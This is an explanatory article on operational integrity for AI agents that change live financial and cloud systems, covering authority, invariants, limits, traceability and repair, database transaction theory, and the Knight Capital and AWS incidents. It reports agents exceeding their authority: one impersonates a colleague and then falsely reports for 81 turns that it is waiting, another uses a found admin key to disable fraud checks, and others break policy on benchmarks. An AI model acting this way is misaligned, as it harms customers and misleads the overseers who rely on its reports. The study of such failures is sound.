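# Operational integrity as a safety criterion for AI agents in live financial and infrastructure systems

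## What it means for an agent's actions to be operationally sound

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling software tools. Companies now connect agents to live systems (also called production systems), where a change affects real customers, money or equipment. Operational integrity is a standard for judging the changes an agent makes there. It covers whether the agent had the authority to make a change, what state the change leaves the system in, how far its effects reach, and whether people can find and correct it afterwards.

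An agent's changes to live systems need their own standard because other software acts on them without anyone reading them first. A customer may notice if a chatbot gives them the wrong bank balance, but if an agent writes the wrong balance into the bank's ledger, other programs will charge overdraft fees and refuse card payments based on it.

### From an instruction to a change in a live system

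A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it assembles the text that the model reads, passes the model's requests to outside tools and keeps track of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. Each request, such as a database query, a payment or a server command, is a tool call. To carry out an instruction, the model interprets it, drafts a plan, selects a tool and fills in its arguments, and the tool then issues ordinary system operations. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this process to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. There is a proof that one C compiler, CompCert, preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Qu and colleagues argue that the field lacks even an adequate statement of what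 such a proof would have to show for agents.

A clerk asks an agent connected to a payments ledger to "pay this week's approved invoices". The agent's first tool call is a query that returns twelve rows and changes nothing. Its second sends a supplier's account, an amount and an invoice number to the payment service, which checks the agent's credentials, writes a debit and a credit, and forwards the order to the bank. The commit is the moment when a change takes effect and others can act on it. Until then, a mistake has no effect and can be corrected. Afterwards, the supplier may ship goods and the transfer may settle. These are external effects, which occur outside the system that the agent can restore.

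Changes to a cluster of servers take effect less directly. Operators of Kubernetes, a widely used program for running clusters, edit a description of the state they want, such as "six copies of the checkout program", and controllers continuously adjust the machines to match it. One short tool call can therefore stop programs on hundreds of machines some minutes later. A reply of "success" means only that the cluster accepted the new description, and customers may still be unable to pay. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment service whose new release lets its cache grow without limit. Memory fills, payments slow down, the checkout software retries them, and the retries add to the load. Restarting a server temporarily reduces the delay but leaves the fault in place. Returning to the previous release removes the cause, but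 recovery is incomplete until service levels and the queues behind the payment service return to normal.

Developers can label in advance which tools could do damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four labels from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A read-only tool has no side effects. A destructive tool acts irreversibly, so the host software should ask the user first. An open-world tool, such as one that sends email, reaches services outside its provider's control. An idempotent tool has the same effect whether it runs once or several times with the same arguments, so it is safe to retry. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sorts tools into read, write and commit, and reserves "commit" for effects that are irreversible or reach past the caller's own area, such as publishing content to every store in a chain. Commit tools always require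 a preview and sometimes an approval gate, which holds the action until a rule, a model or a person allows it. Developers declare all these labels themselves, and labeling a tool read-only does not prevent it from deleting data.

Idempotence is harder to secure with agents than with ordinary programs. Suppose the payment service carries out an order but its reply never arrives. A conventional program resends the identical order under the same reference, and the service discards the duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model instead generates a new request. This request may differ in content or form, so a reference derived from the first may no longer match it, and the service may pay the supplier twice.

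### A working definition and its five parts

Operational integrity has no standard definition for AI agents. A working definition is that an agent acts with operational integrity when every change it makes to a live system is authorised, keeps the system valid, stays within set limits, and can be traced and repaired. A change can fail any one of these five requirements while meeting the other four.

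A change is authorised when a person or rule with the right to permit it has done so. Having a working password does not amount to permission. Suppose an agent may pay invoices of up to $5,000. It finds a manager's key in a shared folder and uses it to pay a genuine invoice for $8,000. The books balance, the day's total stays under its cap, the log is complete and the supplier would return the money on request, but nobody gave the agent authority to make the payment. Wang and colleagues analyse a recorded run with the same gap between access and authority. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner", which the software allowed but the task did not. It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting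 for a reply.

Validity concerns invariants, conditions that must hold before and after every change. In a ledger, debits must equal credits and no invoice may be paid more than once. In a cluster, an invariant might require at least three running copies of the checkout program. For example, an agent might have full authority to restart servers, work on one machine at a time and log each step. If it restarts a copy while another is down for repair, leaving only two running, it violates the invariant, even if it restores the third within a minute and customers notice nothing.

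Limits exist to contain the blast radius: how much of a system, or how many people, one wrong action can affect. Imagine an agent with authority to change a timeout on all four hundred servers, under a rule that new settings go to five of them first. It changes all four hundred at once. The value happens to be right and the agent could reverse it, so no harm follows, yet a wrong value would have hit every customer together. One could file such a rule under authority. Limits earn their own place because they often apply to totals: three hundred refunds of $40 can each fall within an agent's authority and together exceed the daily cap. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, write the condition as a sum over the tool calls $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ in a run,

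$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(\tau_i) \le B^{\text{tool}},$$

where $c(\tau_i)$ is the cost of a call and $B^{\text{tool}}$ the budget. They set similar ceilings on text processed and time taken, and one on risk: the probability that a proposed change violates a policy or an invariant must stay below a threshold $\epsilon$. In a test, that probability has to come from an independent check, because the model's own estimate is part of what is in doubt.

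A change is traceable if a record leads from its effect back to the tool call, the evidence and the instruction behind it. Suppose an agent shares one login with four other programs and pays the right invoice, once, within its limits. The ledger shows the payment and the shared login, but no one can establish which program sent the payment or why. This gap does no damage when nothing goes wrong, but when a change is wrong, it lengthens the detection delay, which is the time until a person or system notices the change, and leaves investigators guessing which other entries to distrust.

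An action can be repaired through rollback or compensation. Rollback returns a system to a recorded earlier state, which suits a change to a server setting. Compensation is a new action that offsets a committed one without erasing it, as a refund does for a mistaken payment. An action can meet every other requirement and still not be repairable. For example, an agent authorized to clear unused disks might delete one within its quota and log the deletion fully, but keep no copy. If an auditor wanted the data the next month, nobody could supply it.

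External effects restrict both forms of repair. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility, gives the example of a public message, whose readers may still know what it said after it is deleted. The problem is worse in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical processes such as power grids and water plants, where restoring a database does not refill a reservoir. The fifth part is more workable if it is read as requiring a planned remedy for each kind of change, and an approval gate before the commit for any change that has no remedy, because a strict reading would forbid an agent to send any email.

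### Other uses of the phrase

The word "integrity" has an older technical meaning. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defined it as "absence of improper system alterations", and added that for security purposes "improper" means "unauthorized". Wang and colleagues carry this tradition over to agents. They specify a task as

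$$S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B),$$

where $G$ is the outcome wanted, $I$ the set of invariants, $\mathcal{A}$ the authorised actions and $B$ the budget. A run passes through states $x_0, \dots, x_T$ by way of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$. The agent has completed the task if $G$ holds in the last state, $x_T$. It has completed it in compliance with policy only if, in addition, every $a_t$ belongs to $\mathcal{A}$ and every invariant holds wherever it applies. Their "integrity" means that the invariants hold and that text planted by outsiders gains no authority over the agent's actions. The formula has a symbol for each of the first three parts of the working definition and none for records or repair.

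Bilal and colleagues come closest to all five. Their survey of agents in network and cloud operations proposes an "operational assurance contract" for each level of autonomy. The contract specifies the tools an agent may use, the evidence it must collect before acting, the gates it cannot bypass, its budgets, and the procedures for rollout, rollback and audit. They offer it as a design template and do not claim that every component has been tested. They also warn that even a sound gate enforces only the policies and invariants that someone has modelled. A change can pass every check and still be wrong because the evidence was stale.

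Two sources use the exact phrase "operational integrity", but with different meanings. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that update their own memory, skills or workflow rules as they work. It uses the phrase for resource use and traceability, including cost ceilings, rate limits, timeouts, stop conditions, a link from an action to its cause, and someone responsible for repairs. The survey has a good reason for singling these out, since a workflow rule can preserve task success while multiplying cost. But it classifies failures of authority separately, so an agent that paid an invoice with a stolen key would not fail on operational integrity if it did so at low cost and with a clean log.

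Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, has a principle for AI financial products called "Reliability and Operational Integrity", which is mostly about correctness. Products should give "consistent, accurate, and predictable outputs", including in rounding, currency conversion and compound interest. The principle also calls for backup channels, a human fallback for agents that act on a consumer's behalf, and logs of changes. Those logs cover developers' changes to the product, whereas traceability in the working definition covers the agent's changes to the accounts.

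The working definition is based on the dependability sense. It adds limits, records and repair because an agent may make hundreds of changes before anyone reviews them, and some of the wrong ones will get past any check. These additions make the definition somewhat vague, because somebody has to choose the limits and decide how much repair is enough. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about the same run.

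### Task success, accuracy, security and good intentions

An agent can complete its task and still violate operational integrity. Suppose an agent told to bring checkout delays below one second finds an administrator's key in a configuration file and meets the target by using the key to switch off fraud screening. An agent can also act soundly without finishing its task. For example, an agent with twelve invoices to pay might pay eleven, then hold the last payment and ask the clerk about it because the supplier's bank details changed the day before. Wang and colleagues call this safe termination, if the specification allows the agent to abstain or escalate. Their agent that renamed its account did neither. An integrity score means little without the completion rate, because an agent that refused every request would have perfect integrity but be useless.

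Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents break rules while completing tasks. They ran three models on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop under written policies, and had GPT-5 judge whether each apparent success had followed the rules. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the setting, were what they call "corrupt", meaning that the agent reached the right end state but committed a violation on the way. On the shop tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58% once they excluded these runs. Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%, below that of Kimi-K2-Thinking, which it had beaten on the ordinary score. The researchers also read all 131 corrupt airline runs by hand and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them.

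The 27–78% range includes more than integrity failures as defined here, because Cao and colleagues also disqualified runs for false statements and unanswered questions, which change nothing in a database. Their closest single measure of integrity is policy compliance, which is whether the agent's actions obeyed the rules. GPT-5 complied in 91% of shop runs and 84% of airline runs, while Mistral-Large-3 complied in 50% and 36%. Newer models have since overtaken all three models, so the gap between the two kinds of score is more likely to last than the exact figures.

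Accuracy is a property of what an agent reports or concludes. Bilal and colleagues note that an agent can name the right cause of an outage and still fail operationally because it prepared no rollback or left no audit trail. Integrity can also decline as ability improves. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) describes agents that improved themselves by a method called SkillOpt. They became more useful on legitimate tasks, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown an improvement. But they also encountered more attacker-controlled content, and unauthorised changes to financial state rose in all three lines of agents in the audit.

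Security and operational integrity overlap, but each covers failures that the other does not. Qu and colleagues define "intent-to-execution integrity" by four properties: every action must trace back to an authenticated user's instruction, sensitive data must not flow where it should not, planted text must not sway the agent's judgment, and tools must do only what they declare. All four defend against an adversary, and Qu and colleagues define the failures they are meant to stop as ones that occur "due to attacks". But an agent can make a duplicate payment after a lost reply, with no attacker involved. Conversely, an intruder who only reads the ledger breaches confidentiality without altering anything.

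The definition does not depend on motives either. The duplicate payment breaks integrity even though nothing about it suggests a bad aim. A model with bad aims could make only sound changes for as long as its permissions and gates held. Its clean record would then be evidence about the controls, but only weak evidence about what the model would do without them.

### Why the kinds of evidence belong together

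No single kind of evidence can establish whether agents meet this standard in practice. Theory establishes which guarantees are possible under stated assumptions, but a particular company's software may not satisfy those assumptions. An incident report proves that a kind of damage can happen, but not how often it does, because uneventful days go unreported. Recorded runs let researchers follow an error step by step, though they often chose those runs because the agent had failed. Simulated banks and clusters allow fair comparisons, but the testers invent the faults. Experiments on safeguards isolate the effect of one control, usually at small scale. Surveys count how many organisations have given agents this power, and official guidance sets out what authorities want, but neither measures whether the safeguards work. Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for agents in service operations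 along similar lines. In their scheme, benchmarks establish comparative accuracy, and replays of past incidents are more realistic but keep the benefit of hindsight. Deployment establishes that people use a system. Only a controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and adverse effects establishes an outcome. Of the 22 systems Zhao and colleagues audited, 20 advised people or investigated without changing anything. The other two could make changes, but neither had evidence from such a comparison.

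## Theory: invariants, transactions and compensation

Accountants and database engineers worked out most of the theory behind operational integrity decades before language models existed. They had in mind programs that take the same steps whenever they receive the same input. Much of the theory also applies to agents, but agents break some of the assumptions its guarantees depend on.

### Permitted procedures and separate duties

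In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses have more to fear from fraud and error than from leaked secrets. Military computer security then focused mainly on who could read secrets, but they thought a commercial system should control who can change a record and by what steps. They took two practices from bookkeeping. In a well-formed transaction, a clerk can change the books only in set ways, such as entering a debit and a matching credit, so a one-sided change shows up when someone adds the columns. Under separation of duty, different people order the goods, record the delivery, record the invoice and approve the payment, so paying for goods that never arrived takes several dishonest people.

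Their model turns these practices into rules for software. Data whose integrity matters, such as account balances, are "constrained data items". An integrity verification procedure checks that these data satisfy every invariant when it runs. Only a fixed set of programs, the transformation procedures, may change these data, and each must turn any valid state into another valid state. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. Every transformation procedure writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.

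Lasting validity then follows by induction. Let $V(x)$ mean that state $x$ satisfies every invariant, and let $P$ be the set of permitted procedures. If

$$V(x_0) \quad \text{and} \quad V(x) \Rightarrow V(p(x)) \ \text{ for every } p \in P,$$

then $V$ holds after any sequence of procedures, whichever ones the user picks. The proof assumes nothing about the user's competence or motives, which makes it attractive for agents. It does assume that the procedures run one at a time, or behave as if they did. It also leaves work for people. Of Clark and Wilson's nine rules, the computer enforces four, and people have to certify the other five, including the claim that each procedure preserves validity.

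A model generates the arguments of a tool call, so this scheme treats them as unconstrained data, like anything a clerk types. The procedure that receives them must convert them into a valid entry or reject them. An agent that can pay only through such a procedure fits the scheme, but one with a general database login does not, because it can overwrite a balance directly. Separation of duty applies less well to agents. It works because two clerks seldom make the same mistake, whereas two agents that run the same language model may misread an invoice in the same way.

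Clark and Wilson have rules that correspond to authority, validity and traceability in the working definition, but none that corresponds to repair. Their paper prompted a three-day workshop that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes the workshop's result as a foundation for further progress in defining a model of integrity, so the definition was not settled then either.

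### The four database guarantees

In database engineering, a transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit. In 1983 Theo Härder and Andreas Reuter coined the acronym ACID for its four guarantees: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) restates all four for a task that an agent carries out over many steps.

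| Guarantee | A $500 transfer inside one database | Version for an agent's task, from Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | The debit and the credit both happen, or neither does | Effects become visible only if every required step succeeds; otherwise the system rolls back or compensates the recoverable ones |
| Consistency | The transfer leaves every declared rule satisfied, such as "no balance below zero" | The steps may vary between runs, but the committed result must meet its conditions and rest on evidence |
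| Isolation | Simultaneous transfers end as if they had run one after another | Agents that work at the same time may interfere only in ways that a declared policy permits |
| Durability | A confirmed transfer survives a crash | Effects, evidence and recovery information outlast the text the model is working from |

Databases commonly use a log to achieve atomicity. Before the database changes a balance, it writes the old value to the log. If the machine crashes after the debit and before the credit, the database restores the old value when it restarts. For isolation, it usually locks the records that a transaction touches until the transaction commits. Suppose an account holds $600 and two programs each try to send $500 from it. Without isolation, both programs read a balance of $600, send $500 and write a new balance of $100. The account then shows $100 although $1,000 has left it. With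 a lock, the second program would have to wait for the first to finish, and would then read a balance of $100 and reject the transfer.

The agent versions of atomicity, isolation and consistency are weaker. Atomicity covers only "recoverable" effects, which exclude an email the agent has already sent. Isolation is harder to enforce because, as Sun and colleagues point out, agents can interfere with each other through shared prompts, memories and tool budgets as well as through records, and an agent often discovers which resources it needs only as it works. For consistency, their system relies partly on the probability the model assigns to its own output. This is a weaker check than a database rule such as "no balance below zero", which either holds or fails, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong payment.

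### Sagas

Locks suit transactions that last milliseconds. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) considers transactions that last hours or days, such as processing an insurance claim. Such a transaction makes others wait for the records it has locked and raises the risk of deadlock, in which two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. In an earlier analysis cited there, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of the number of records a transaction touches, so a transaction ten times larger would deadlock ten thousand times as often. An agent would cause the same problems if it held its locks while waiting for a model's replies, slow tools and a manager's approval.

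Their remedy was to give up atomicity for the whole and keep it for the parts. A saga is a long transaction that a programmer has divided into a sequence of short ones, $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$. Each commits as soon as it finishes and releases its locks. For each step except the last, the programmer also supplies a compensating transaction $C_i$, which offsets the effect of $T_i$. The system then guarantees that it will run either the full sequence

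$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$$

or, for some $j$ with $0 \le j < n$, the sequence

$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1.$$

Say an agent reserves $500 in a department's budget ($T_1$), orders a printer ($T_2$) and then fails to book its delivery ($T_3$). The system cancels the order ($C_2$) and then releases the budget ($C_1$). It undoes the steps in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Releasing the money first would leave an order with no budget reserved for it.

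Compensation reverses a transaction's own change without restoring the old values. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a transaction reserves a seat on a flight, and the reservation later has to be cancelled. Suppose the flight had 40 reservations, the transaction made it 41, and another customer then made it 42. The compensation must subtract one, leaving 41, because restoring the saved figure of 40 would erase the other customer's booking. An agent that "undoes" its work by restoring yesterday's copy of a shared table can do the same kind of damage.

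The guarantee also does not cover isolation. Other programs can see and use the results of a half-finished saga, and Garcia-Molina and Salem state that the system makes no attempt to notify or cancel them when a compensation runs. If a treasury program detects a shortfall caused by a mistaken payment and borrows money overnight, a refund the next morning does not cancel the loan. A longer detection delay can allow more of these secondary effects.

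Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a long transaction that withdraws money in its first step, keeps the amount in the program's memory, and deposits it in its third step. An audit that runs in between finds money missing. They recommend storing the amount in the database, in a table of funds in transit, and having the audit program check that table. An agent's working text is program memory in this sense. If it contains the only record that $500 is moving between accounts, the books are wrong until the agent finishes, and they may stay wrong if the agent crashes.

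The system must also know how to compensate a step by the time the step commits, so it records the name of the compensating program and the data it needs. An agent that works out how to undo its changes only after a failure does not meet this condition. The compensations must succeed as well. A compensation with a bug will probably fail each time the system runs it, and the saga can then go neither forwards nor backwards. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest supplying an alternative version of the compensation or calling in a programmer. They admit that calling in a programmer is inelegant, but a stalled saga holds no locks, so other work can continue during the repair.

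Some actions have no good compensation. A second letter can explain a mistake in the first, and a bank can stop a cheque, but nothing offsets a missile launch. Agent systems that adapt sagas face the same range of actions, so *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades tool calls from reversible through compensable to irreversible. Where compensation is impossible, a saga can still recover by going forward. The system saves its place before each step and retries from there until the work is complete. This works only if every step eventually succeeds and the system can tell whether the interrupted step took effect. A database's log shows this for steps inside that database, but it may not for a request sent to somebody else's computer.

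### Effects that have left the system

In rollback recovery, programs running a long computation across several machines periodically save their states, called checkpoints, to storage that survives a crash. After a failure, the programs return to their checkpoints and continue. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains why this fails when the system interacts with the outside world. A printer cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has dispensed. If a cash machine dispenses $100, crashes and returns to a checkpoint from a minute earlier, its records will still include the $100 that the customer has taken.

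This difficulty is called the output commit problem. The standard solution is to release an output only once the system is sure to be able to recover the state from which it sent that output. The cash machine therefore saves a record of the withdrawal before it opens the drawer. The customer waits a little longer and the machine runs a little slower, and the survey measures both effects. The rule keeps the system's records from contradicting what has already happened outside, but it does not make the cash recoverable.

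Many recovery methods record events instead of taking frequent checkpoints, which saves work. They assume that a rerun program behaves the same way between unpredictable events, such as the arrival of a message, and that the system can log each such event in enough detail to replay it. A language model often gives different outputs for the same text, so calling it again may not reproduce the original output. Developers can restore the assumption by treating each model output as an unpredictable event. The harness saves the exact text before acting on it and reads the saved copy during recovery. Wang and colleagues observe that agent frameworks often don't record which effects they have already released, and that some agents can repeat committed actions, including payments, after a rollback.

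The survey also covers only programs that fail by stopping. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions keeps sending well-formed requests, and a checkpoint taken after the misunderstanding preserves it.

### Where agents strain the theory

Wang and colleagues identify three features of agents that give these old problems a new form. One, discussed in the previous section, is that the model writes each request afresh, so the receiving software may not recognise a retry as a duplicate.

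Integrity checks can confirm that nobody has altered a stored item, but not that the item is true. For example, an agent might read a supplier's new bank details in a forged email and save them. The account number has the right format, the checksum matches, and every later read returns exactly what the agent stored, but the payment goes to a thief. Summaries can also introduce false information without an attacker. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that changes "not checked" to "verified". They propose that an agent's memory record the source, time and uncertainty of each fact, along with the conclusions that depend on it, so that a correction also invalidates those conclusions. Such a record would help an investigator find the forged email, but only after someone suspected a problem.

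Agents also use services they do not control. Databases that cooperate closely can use two-phase commit, in which a coordinator asks each database to prepare its part of a change and orders the commit only after all of them have confirmed that they can finish. Each database keeps its records locked while it waits. Independent organisations rarely agree to this. The problem predates agents. *Overview of Multidatabase Transaction Management* (Breitbart, Garcia-Molina and Silberschatz, 1992) describes systems that join several databases, each with complete control over the transactions at its own site. A company's agent is in a similar position when it calls a bank, an email provider and a cloud host in one task. It can restore its own notes, but it can only ask the other services to reverse what they have done.

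### One invoice, two payments

All of this comes together in a single failed payment. A company owes a supplier $500 on invoice 1047 and tells its agent to pay. The specification from the previous section, $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$, states what the agent should achieve and under what conditions. Suppose the company fills it in as follows:

- $G$, the goal: the ledger shows invoice 1047 as paid.
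- $I$, the invariants: total debits equal total credits.
- $\mathcal{A}$, the authorised actions: reading invoices, and paying approved ones of up to $5,000.
- $B$, the budget: twenty tool calls.

The agent sends the payment service a request to pay $500 with the memo "Invoice 1047, October cleaning". The service makes the payment, but its reply gets lost. After thirty seconds the agent's software reports a timeout. The model reasonably tries again, generating a new request with the memo "Payment for inv. 1047 (cleaning, Oct.)".

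The payment service checks for duplicates by computing a fingerprint from the account, the amount and the memo, and it rejects any request whose fingerprint matches one from earlier that day. The new memo produces a new fingerprint, so the service pays again. This time the reply arrives, and the agent reports that it has paid the invoice.

The ledger now contains these entries:

| Entry | Debit: owed to suppliers | Credit: cash |
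|---|---|---|
| First payment | $500 | $500 |
| Second payment | $500 | $500 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The supplier has $500 too much, yet the run counts as policy-compliant completion. The agent took only authorised actions and used three of its twenty calls, the ledger shows the invoice as paid, and the one invariant holds. The books balance, and each payment was an atomic, durable and well-formed transaction, with a debit and a matching credit.

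The fault lies in $I$. "Debits equal credits" detects a missing half of an entry, and a duplicate payment has both halves. Let $n_i$ be the number of payments against invoice $i$. The invariant that the company needed is

$$n_i \le 1 \quad \text{for every invoice } i.$$

After the second payment, $n_{1047} = 2$ and the check fails. Wang and colleagues distinguish an error, a deviation in a system's state, from a failure, a violation of the specification. The extra payment was an error under either version of $I$, but only the longer version makes it a failure that a test would report. The count also requires the ledger to store invoice numbers in a separate field. If the number appears only in the memo, a program cannot reliably group payments by invoice.

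A nightly invariant check would find the duplicate payment only after the money had gone. Preventing it requires an idempotent retry, usually done with an idempotency key, which stays the same for every attempt at one intended payment. The model must not write the key, because it might change it between attempts. The company's accounting system can issue the key when a clerk approves the invoice and save it before anyone attempts to pay. The harness then attaches the key to every payment request for that invoice, and the payment service stores the key and the payment in the same database transaction.

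When the second request arrives, the service finds the key and returns the result of the first payment, whatever the memo contains. If the first request never arrived, the service finds no key and makes the payment. The agent can therefore retry safely after a timeout, even though it can't know whether the first request arrived. Wang and colleagues cite LIMBO, a 2026 benchmark in which frontier models repeated a write that was still in progress, or that the system had delivered twice, in 56–74% of episodes. Putting a key on every write reduced the duplicate rate in that benchmark from 28% to 4%.

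Small design mistakes can undo the protection. If a harness creates a new key for each tool call, the retry gets a new key and the service pays twice. If a service deletes keys after a day, it can't recognise a duplicate request from an agent that resumes the task two days later. If the retry carries the old key but the amount is $550, the service should refuse the request and alert someone rather than pay or report success, because the two requests no longer describe the same payment.

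Some services do not accept keys, so the agent should look for the first payment before sending another. A search that finds nothing may mean only that the payment is still in progress, in which case the agent does best to hold the task and ask the clerk. If the specification allows for that, the result is safe termination, because the agent has not guessed whether the payment reached the supplier's account. If a duplicate has already gone out, the company must use compensation and ask the supplier for a refund, which may take weeks to arrive.

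### Choosing the invariants

Theory can establish guarantees that no number of test runs can. If a payment procedure issues at most one payment for each key, and the agent has no other way to pay, then no agent can pay twice under one key, however strangely it words its requests. This is also true of future models. The guarantee applies only if the service stores the key together with the payment, the agent has no second login, and the log survives a crash, all of which an engineer can inspect.

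A proof of this kind takes the list of invariants as given. Even "each invoice is paid at most once" turns out to be a poor rule for many companies. It forbids paying in instalments, and it still reports a violation after the supplier has returned the extra $500. A better version limits the net amount:

$$\text{payments}_i - \text{refunds}_i \le \text{amount due}_i.$$

This check permits two instalments of $250 and catches two payments of $500. But if the agent pays the first $250 instalment twice, the total is $500 and the check passes, although the second instalment was not due until next month. A duplicate payment can also pass if the supplier sends its bill by email and by post, and two clerks enter it as invoices 1047 and 1052. The agent pays each invoice once, in full, under a separate key, so every invariant holds even though the company has paid for the same cleaning twice.

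## Case reports: automation and agents that damaged live systems

The double payment of invoice 1047 was an invented example. In real incidents, companies often learn which invariant they needed or which permission they should have withheld only after the damage is done. Two of the best-documented incidents involved no language model, so they help separate the risks that agents add from those of any fast program connected to a live system.

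### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its automated order router traded hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had ordered. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

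The router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. It had once included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop, and did not retest the function.

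In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. "Yes" had meant "run Power Peg" and would now mean "use the new programme". Staff installed the code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

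On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which generated millions of child orders from 212 parent orders. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After 45 minutes, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The invariant that would have caught this is simple. If parent order $i$ is for $q_i$ shares and its child orders produce trades of $e_{i1}, e_{i2}, \dots$ shares, then

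$$\sum_j e_{ij} \le q_i.$$

Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were full, but it did not pass this information to the router. The SEC criticised the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares built up in an account that had a $2 million limit, but no automated control enforced it. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

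Knight also had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

An attempted rollback then made matters worse. With orders still going out, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Going back to the previous software is a standard response to a bad release, but it restores only the parts of a system that it covers. Incoming orders still carried the flag in its new sense, and the older software read it in the old sense, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

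Knight could not undo the effects on the market by repairing its own systems. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the market-access rule.

Knight had an earlier, smaller accident of a kind that has recurred with AI agents. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using that data to generate live price quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system, but the SEC later criticised it for not considering whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

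### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs many services that depend on DynamoDB, one of its databases. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on October 19, 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB.

Programs find a service by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company's own automation emptied DynamoDB's entry. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, the Enactor, write the latest plan into the directory. Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. The failure then took four steps:

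1. One Enactor made its check, started work and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the newest to every address.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The second Enactor, cleaning up, deleted plans that were many generations old. One of these was the plan now in force, so every address for the service disappeared.

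The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

This was a failure of isolation, like the one in which two programs each send $500 from an account that holds $600. Each update ran as a transaction, but the plan's age was checked beforehand, outside the transactions. The clean-up also needed its own invariant that it would never delete the plan in use.

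Engineers identified the faulty record within 50 minutes and had restored it by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon. EC2, the service that starts rented machines, keeps a "lease" on each physical server and renews it through regular checks that use DynamoDB. The leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When it returned, EC2's management software tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers restricted incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, and all the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

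New machines could start again, but a backlog delayed their network settings. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, began using some of the new machines before the settings arrived. Health checks on these machines alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers kept removing the machines and putting them back. The extra work slowed the health checks and set off an automatic failover that took usable capacity out of service until engineers turned off the failover at 9:36 a.m. The failed checks also shut down machines belonging to Lambda, which runs short programs for customers.

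Correcting the original change was a small part of the repair, because other systems had spent two and a half hours responding to it. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also announced a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which limits the damage even if the health checks are wrong.

### Agents that deleted databases

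Knight's router and AWS's Enactors ran human-written code with the permissions their tasks required. In the agent incidents, a model generated a destructive command that nobody had requested, and the receiving system accepted it because the credentials were valid.

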